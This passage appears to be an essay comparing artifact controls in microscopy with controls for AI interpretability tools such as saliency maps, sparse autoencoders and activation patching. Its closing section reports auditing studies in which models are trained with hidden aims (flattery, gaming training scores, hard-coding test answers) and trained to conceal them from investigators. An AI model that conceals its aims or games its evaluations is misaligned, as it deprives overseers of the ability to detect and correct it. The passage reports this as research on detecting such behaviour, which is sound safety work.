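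Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects Culp's account and doubts that robustness has much value as evidence. He argues that microbiologists instead used "reliable process reasoning", first establishing that a procedure is reliable and then believing what it shows. This describes Nanninga's comparison well, since he needed good reason to trust freezing more than osmium, not agreement among a majority of methods.

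Agreement still matters in Hudson's account, because microbiologists also needed evidence that freezing was reliable. The regrowth of frozen yeast was useful evidence because it did not depend on whether mesosomes exist. Later frozen preparations added support, although freezing could have caused the same errors in all of them. Rasmussen is persuasive about the early years, when people gave too much weight to similar preparations. Hudson seems to explain the reversal best, with the agreement that Culp emphasises in a supporting role.

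In 2001 Rasmussen argued that microbiologists, like experimenters in general, had not kept to any constant method. Hudson replied in 2003. Nanninga, whose experiments they were discussing, observed that epistemologists "disagree about thinking about science".

### Other tests for artifacts

In comparisons like Nanninga's, a microscopist changes one step of the preparation to see whether the structure changes too. A change does not prove that the structure is an artifact, because a real object can also look different when it is prepared differently. *The Stack* (2013) describes a new structure in an Antarctic bacterium. The structure looked like parallel sticks or ovals, depending on the technique and the plane of the section. Its discoverers had the mesosome in mind as a warning. Three-dimensional reconstructions showed a pile of discs, which look like sticks from the side and ovals at an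 angle.

Microscopists can also test whether a structure is real by manipulating it. Hacking describes pushing a fine glass needle into one part of a cell and watching fluid come out of the needle's tip. If the part responds as a real object would, it is unlikely to be an optical artifact. This test is most useful in living cells, where no fixative could have created the structure.

A microscopist can calibrate the instrument on an object of known structure. The lettered grids that Skaer used began as large ink drawings, which the makers shrank photographically and reproduced in metal. Many kinds of microscope show the same letters on them. Hacking uses this against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that people do not see through microscopes because they cannot check the object with the naked eye. The makers know the grid's structure because they gave it that structure. This is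 a strong argument about lenses and beams, but a metal grid does not shrink, leak or clot in a fixative, so an anatomist who wants to calibrate a stain needs tissue whose structure is already known.

In a blank control, the researcher applies the whole procedure to material that lacks the structure. If the structure appears anyway, the procedure can create it. In 1899 the physiologist William Hardy treated cell-free solutions of protein with common fixatives and obtained nets much like those that microscopists had described inside cells. Three years earlier, Raphael Liesegang had put silver nitrate on cell-free gelatin containing potassium dichromate. These two chemicals are the main ingredients of the black reaction, and they formed regular rings of silver chromate.

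Comparing treated cells with untreated ones may not show whether a structure existed before fixation. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* (2022) reports mesosome-like membranes in many *Bacillus subtilis* cells exposed to diaphorin, a toxin, but no conspicuous ones in untreated cells. If both groups were fixed the same way, fixation alone cannot explain the difference. The toxin may have folded the membranes while the cells were alive, or weakened them so that the fixative folded them more easily. Freezing treated cells without a fixative would help distinguish these possibilities.

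The case for an artifact is much stronger if someone can explain how it arises. Dubochet and colleagues found that cutting badly damaged their frozen sections, but they could recognise the damage because it always followed the direction of the knife. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures Induced by the Membrane Domain of HMG-CoA Reductase* (2021) gives a geometrical explanation for convoluted membranes that appeared after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing. Fixation may remove water from the spaces the membranes enclose without reducing the membranes' area. If a round sac loses half its volume, a smooth sphere enclosing the remaining volume uses only 63 percent of the original membrane, so the surplus has to fold.

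### What anatomists could test by 1906

Anatomists had most of these tests when Golgi and Cajal gave their Nobel lectures, but they rarely applied them to the joins most important to Golgi's network theory.

| Test | Available by 1906 | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | Silver, mercury, methylene blue and neurofibril stains; Sherrington's reflexes | Every stain depended on a light microscope |
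| Varying the preparation | Single and double impregnation; young and adult animals | Whether the finest twigs always stop staining at a certain thickness |
| Intervention | Cutting fibres and following their decay or regrowth | What happens at the last branches of an axon |
| Calibration on known tissue | Black reaction on the bile channels of the liver | Whether silver would cross joins between much thinner branches |
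| Blank controls | Hardy's protein solutions and Liesegang's gelatin | Whether similar effects produced false joins or endings in nerve tissue |
| Explaining the artifact | Nansen on the dotted substance; Jäderholm on neurofibril nets | Which apparent joins in Golgi's network were only overlaps |

The tests worked best for larger structures. By 1906 they had supported the existence of dendritic spines and, less strongly, of the Golgi apparatus. They had also provided evidence against Gerlach's claim that dendrites join together.

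The liver provided a partial test of whether the black reaction could reveal a network of fine axon branches. Bile channels form a real network between the liver cells, and histologists of the 1890s had filled it using the black reaction, showing that silver chromate can reveal a continuous network where one exists. This favored Cajal's view, but the channels are wider than the thinnest axon branches and lie outside the cells, so silver might not spread through a network of fused axons in the same way.

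Microscopists also lacked a test for false joins, which comparing sections of different thickness could have provided. If fibres are spread evenly through the tissue, the number in a section is proportional to its thickness *t*. The number of pairs that cross in a flat view then rises with *t*², while the number of real joins rises only with *t*. Halving the thickness should therefore leave half the real joins but only a quarter of the crossings. Golgi's surviving sections are about twice as thick as Cajal's, so a similar area of equally well-stained tissue would contain about four times as many crossings. A careful observer can already reject most of these by refocusing, and the comparison could not identify fibres so close in depth that both stay in focus. But the comparison required only a microtome and a count of the apparent joins, and Golgi could have made it with his own stain.

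## Controlled tests of interpretability tools for artifacts

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can run a control that no anatomist had. They can build a second network with the same design but with random numbers in place of the learned ones, then apply the same tool to both. This null control is the counterpart of microscopists' blank controls, such as Liesegang's gelatin. It is a much closer match than gelatin is to a brain, because the random network has exactly the same wiring as the trained one.

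### What the tools describe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A series of layers then combines these numbers using weights, which are numbers set during training. The numbers an input produces inside the network are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Researchers can read every activation exactly, but each layer has thousands of them per token, and few mean anything by themselves.

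Four common tools try to make activations readable:

- A saliency map colours the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, by how much they seem to influence the output.
- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers call the items features and hope that each one stands for a single concept.
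- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes.

An SAE approximates a list of activations **x** as *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ, where each **d** is a feature's direction and nearly all the *z*s are zero. Training reduces the error of this sum while keeping few features active, but it does not require a feature to match a step in the network's own computation.

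In patching, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

### Saliency maps and single neurons

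The best-known early null control is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the maps. Some popular methods produced much the same map as before, outlining the object in the picture even though the network could no longer recognise it. Those maps therefore could not show how the trained network recognised the object. Other methods passed, including simple gradients, whose maps changed when the weights were randomised.

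*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, cites later studies in which small changes to an image made the maps unstable, and others in which researchers altered a map without changing the network's prediction. But Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the 2018 test was not conclusive, because its results depended partly on the choice of images and tasks.

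In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a different problem in BERT, a language model from Google. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Bolukbasi's team tried this on several collections of text and found that the same neuron could seem to stand for unrelated concepts in different collections. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the strongest examples can share a theme that has little to do with the neuron's full behaviour. The team recommended checking every interpretation on several datasets.

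Many researchers concluded that single neurons mix several concepts, so they turned to directions that combine many neurons, which are what SAEs look for. Bolukbasi's team had already found the same illusion in such combinations, so this change did not remove the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported responses in the fish's brain because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The position paper repeats the mistake on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was favourable. The usual correction for multiple tests should remove these results.

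A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and a statistical correction would not solve that problem because the information really is in the activations. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn to detect a word like "terrible". The probe's success therefore does not show that the network computes sentiment.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

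Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to SAEs, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as input activations and allowed 32 features to be active per token.

The researchers compared the trained models with three random versions. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training. They also ran a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

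To score the features, the researchers sampled 100 from each SAE and gave a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, text examples that activated each one. The larger model wrote a description of the feature, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

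| Network | Interpretability score | Tokens that activate a typical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | More varied in later layers |
| Three random versions | Close to trained | One or a few, even in later layers |
| Noise control | Low | Many, with no clear pattern |

The SAEs also reconstructed activations from the random networks about as accurately as those from the trained ones. Training some SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results. In one check, an SAE with a much shorter list of features, only four of them active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its interpretability scores stayed about the same. This suggests that the score is insensitive to reconstruction accuracy as well as to the difference between trained and random networks.

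Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to only one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted a single description.

One feature from a random network responded to "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Another responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, running shoes or training simulators. Both features follow spelling rather than meaning. Llama's description of the "trainers" feature began with people who train others, which fits only some of the examples.

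Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse, meaning that only a few of many possible items are active at once, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If **x** = *D***z**, where **z** is mostly zeros, then multiplying by random weights *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**, which has the same sparse **z**. The second is that random layers make the data sparser. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could describe the output with fewer active features at the same accuracy. They leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control suggests that a feature can track a word only if the word enters the network in the same form each time.

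SAEs had passed earlier controls. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) found more interpretable features in a trained one-layer transformer than in a random one, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs recovered the state of a board game better from trained networks than from random ones. The second test had an advantage because the researchers knew the position of every piece.

The failed control shows that a high average score does not separate learned structure from artifact. If 80 percent of features pass some threshold in both a trained network and a random one (invented figures), a pass multiplies the odds that a feature reflects training by 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, leaving them unchanged. This does not mean the features are false, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that they are. Similarly, silver chromate forms rings in cell-free gelatin, but the neurons that Golgi filled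 with it were real.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) random instead. Using Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with constrained ones, whose feature directions stayed close to their random starting points. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features pick out known concepts. On a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, the constrained SAEs scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72.

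"Close to random" was a loose limit, however, and these SAEs could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to the start. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, because Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations at this point in the model.

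The stricter versions support this reading. With the directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one comparison the share of variation that the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The test for known concepts still hardly distinguished the two versions, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting. That test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, so some will match by chance.

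Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 67 percent of the variation but found almost none of the true features. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43 percent and the rest found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Heap and colleagues also used TopK, so a design's success at recovering true features from artificial data does not ensure that its high interpretability scores on a real network are meaningful.

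### Whether the features help

If SAE features capture a network's concepts, they might make better inputs for probes than raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

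For each task, they chose the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods that used the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best method on one set of data and measured it on another, first choosing from the standard methods alone and then with the SAE probes included.

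With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly mislabeled up to half the training examples. SAE probes brought no overall gain in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data, such as when the language changed.

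This result does not show that the features are artifacts. Even real features might not help, because a probe on raw activations already has access to everything the SAE receives, and the SAE loses some of that information in reconstruction. The result does remove the argument that SAE features must be genuine because they improve practical work, although Kantamneni and colleagues cite a few tasks where SAEs helped, including removing bias from a classifier.

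### Can patching create the effect it measures?

Patching changes the network, so it may create artifacts, just as fixation produced mesosomes in bacteria that had none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching only one direction in the activations could do this.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It has three internal units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first varies but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

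Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which the network never uses, yet it appears to have found where the network stores its input.

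Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means the model has no preference on average.

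| Location in GPT-2 Small | Patch along the trained direction | Same, without the part that later components ignore | Patch of the whole location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block of neurons in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the block of neurons, most of the effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole block did not help. Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with an even stronger effect in that block after replacing its weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same tests, so they recommend using the method mainly there.

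Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They showed that removing the ignored part also makes clearly genuine directions look spurious. In the three-unit network, a patch along the third unit keeps only 20 percent of its effect after this step, even though the output depends entirely on that unit. They also noted that the suspect patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find anything.

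Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't identify an illusion by itself. Makelov and colleagues still have a good case for an illusion in GPT-2, because the results of patching the whole block and of randomising its weights both support it. The low success rate is a good reason not to read much into that direction, but it does not explain why a block with random weights contains a stronger one.

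Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later studied how far patches push a network from its normal state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, they found such shifts with three common methods, including SAEs. The shifts are hard to avoid even in a simple case. If natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote Wu's reply, consider such a shift harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but not if it activates a pathway the network does not normally use.

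In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test sentences, so the researchers knew which patches depended on them. Two common measures of distance from natural activations identified those patches poorly, scoring at most 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Another test held later neurons within the ranges they show in normal runs and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. It scored 0.82 or higher when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range.

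Liu and Chen then applied this test to the models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This suggests that patching rarely produces the more conspicuous kind of artifact on these tasks, but the test could have missed pathways that keep every neuron within its range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of the successes in one grammar test relied on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from the search for those patches, so 30 percent is not an estimate for ordinary patching.

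## When one network supports several accounts of its workings

A tool that passes a random-weights control has detected something that depends on training, but its description of the network may not be the only good one. Researchers have applied the same tool twice to one network and obtained different features, and they have found tens of thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden neurons. Anatomists also had evidence that fit more than one account, but they could hope that a better microscope would settle the question. Researchers who study artificial networks can't hope for the same from a better instrument, because they can already read every number in the network.

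### Different features from different random starts

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs find the features a network really uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

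An SAE lists its features in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match up the two SAEs' features before comparing them. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other SAE on both encoder weights and decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their features. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent.

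Features without a partner scored lower for interpretability on average, but some had very good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trains a single SAE can therefore miss a sensible feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

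A larger study had more favourable results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52 percent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer. They compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

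Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features tended to track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also propose a reason for the instability. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the region of activation space they covered did. For example, an activation might lie in a plane, 3 units east and 4 units north of the centre. One SAE could represent it exactly as 3 units of an east feature plus 4 units of a north feature. Another could represent it just as exactly as 5 units of a single feature that points straight at it. That feature is about 53 degrees from the east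 feature, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6, so a matching test would count the two as different.

The researchers reproduced this effect in artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 confined to a plane. The independent features reappeared almost every time, while the others reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane can cause instability, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

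Stability is a useful check because it catches an error that interpretability scores miss. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the feature descriptions still scored well. Gerasimov and colleagues also remedied some of the instability by pooling features from several runs and using the most stable ones to start a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

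Agreement still depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 percent when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. It also reports that six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable (0.87, where 0.5 is chance), which offers a way to check stability with less computation.

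However, agreement between seeds does not prove that a feature is real. The older ReLU design was the most stable SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, with 81 percent of its features stable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the newer TopK design. Runs of the same design share its assumptions, so they can agree on an artifact, just as several chemically fixed preparations all showed mesosomes. A different design would give a more independent check.

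### No natural size for the list

A researcher also has to decide how many features an SAE should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any choice gives "canonical" units, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

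To see what larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added, the researchers moved features from them into smaller SAEs. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAEs' features were incomplete. Others repeated information that the smaller SAEs already had, and the researchers could swap them for the smaller SAEs' own features.

The larger lists were not more fundamental, though. Leask and colleagues explain why with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and needs two to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and needs only one. Training rewards descriptions with few active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though colour and shape are simpler parts.

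They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The original feature can therefore be divided, but the network does not necessarily build its representation of Einstein from those parts. Like the first SAE, the second is trained to favor short sums, so it could find a neat decomposition that the network never uses. Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful, and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

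### Concepts that an SAE is built to find

The design of an SAE limits which concepts it can pick out, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions*. In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts correspond to activations near 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A feature active above 1.5 responds to the second and third concepts, and one active below 2.5 responds to the first and second. No single feature can respond to the middle concept alone.

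| SAE design | Where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate |
| TopK | In certain ranges of direction | Those that lie in different directions and need equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that lie far apart |

Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE, which they designed, with the others on artificial clusters of points. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature responds to every member of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for a cluster that a flat boundary could not separate. SpaDE scored 1 for both. In another test, with clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variation only when it could use more features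 at once than the cluster had dimensions.

The team designed SpaDE for data with exactly the properties that the artificial data had, so its success there is unsurprising. The other designs' failures are more informative, because reconstruction error alone might not have revealed them. SpaDE also did best on activations from an image model, but it sometimes split one cluster into several, and Hindupur and colleagues do not recommend it for every purpose.

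Some concepts have shapes that allow more than one good description. In some language models, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes between capturing such a shape with a few directions whose combinations include the whole circle and capturing it with landmark points along the circle. A tool that assumes directions will produce a different list of features from one that assumes points. This differs from ordinary theory-ladenness because the assumption is part of the tool's formula and affects the result whatever the user believes.

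### Several readings of one small circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a network follows. They often look first for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then try to work out what each neuron in it represents. Even a tiny circuit can be consistent with several interpretations of its neurons.

A network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. Such a network could have two neurons with the values 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, and later neurons that output 1 if the sum of these values is between 1.5 and 4.5.

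| Inputs (*a*, *b*) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A researcher has to choose a cut-off to translate each neuron into a yes-or-no statement. With cut-offs of 0.5 for neuron 1 and 2.5 for neuron 2, neuron 1 stands for "at least one input is 1" and neuron 2 for "both inputs are 1". The network then seems to output 1 when the first statement is true and the second is false. With a cut-off of 1.5 for both, neuron 1 stores *a*, neuron 2 stores *b*, and the network seems to output 1 when *a* and *b* differ. Both accounts fit every row of the table.

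Patching can test these accounts further. Suppose the researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but sets neuron 1 to 1, its value in a run on (0, 1). The total is then 1, so the output is 0. The "stored inputs" account correctly predicts this, but the "at least one" account predicts 1. If the researcher makes the same change to a run on (1, 0), the total is 2 and the output is 1, but the "stored inputs" account predicts 0. So neither account is quite right, although both looked perfect before the patches.

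Patching does not always narrow the choice this much. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 that passed every patching test, with at least one for each algorithm.

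Every network had more than one circuit explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm found in two places in a network as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which provide little data to rule explanations out. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several functions at once. But the problem does not seem confined to XOR, since the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 working circuits.

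Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could reasonably accept several explanations, as long as they agree on the inputs that matter. But explanations that agree on every tested input may still differ on a new one, and then it is important to know which is correct.

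### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues had criticised, starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for the places where a network stores its variables. It uses an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations so that each variable has a place of its own. Researchers usually allow only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if they allow any reversible map, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five conditions:

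- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The map can be thought of as an enormous lookup table. Because different inputs produce different activations, the activations identify the input. The table can then list the value of every variable in the algorithm for that input, whether or not the network computes it. When a researcher replaces one of these values with a value from another input, the table has to turn the result back into activations. The third condition guarantees that some activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Every patch succeeds only because the table lists these activations.

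Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Pythia models unfinished sentences about two people, like those Makelov and colleagues had used. Their proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. They used a small neural network as the map and matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. Those models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last condition, and the map must have supplied the ability they lacked.

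When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Maps limited to rotations gave more sensible results, approaching a perfect match only as the model learned the task. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to unlimited maps but a weaker one to the methods that most researchers use.

Rotations, however, work only if the network stores each variable along straight directions, and there is evidence that networks store some variables differently. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, while a more flexible kind of linear map could link unrelated features. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned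 Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead assumes that one account is already correct and examines which changes of representation would keep it correct.

### Searching for a hidden aim

If researchers could read a model's aims from its internals, they might detect an aim that the model conceals in conversation. They test their tools by training a hidden aim or habit into a model and asking an investigator to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting the scoring system that developers use in training. The teams' tools included SAEs.

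In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI investigator. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Some copies learned from documents that described the behaviour, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator could make ten guesses in each run.

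| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many machine-written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table do not examine the model's internals. Internal tools helped with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. These averages include the honesty changes, which hurt results because the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

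SAEs helped in some cases. In one group of 16 runs, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation once with chat alone and eight times with an SAE, which revealed features about AI governance. But machine-written prompts led to the answer in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, a model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator did not draw the right conclusion, partly because it was a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of such clues.

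*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence for internal tools. The researchers added three hidden aims to Mistral and Qwen models, including promoting a fictional dessert and defending Ptolemy's epicycles. They trained SAEs on the part of the activations that a set of reference features could not explain, and found features that were 5 to 22 times more active when the model pursued the planted aim. Suppressing these features reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent to zero and did not produce it in control conversations. This is good evidence that the features controlled the behaviour. The search for them is less impressive, because the researchers trained each SAE on conversations in which the hidden aim was already visible.

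### How natural are planted aims?

A planted aim may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models in the same three habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each habit, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it from the activations.

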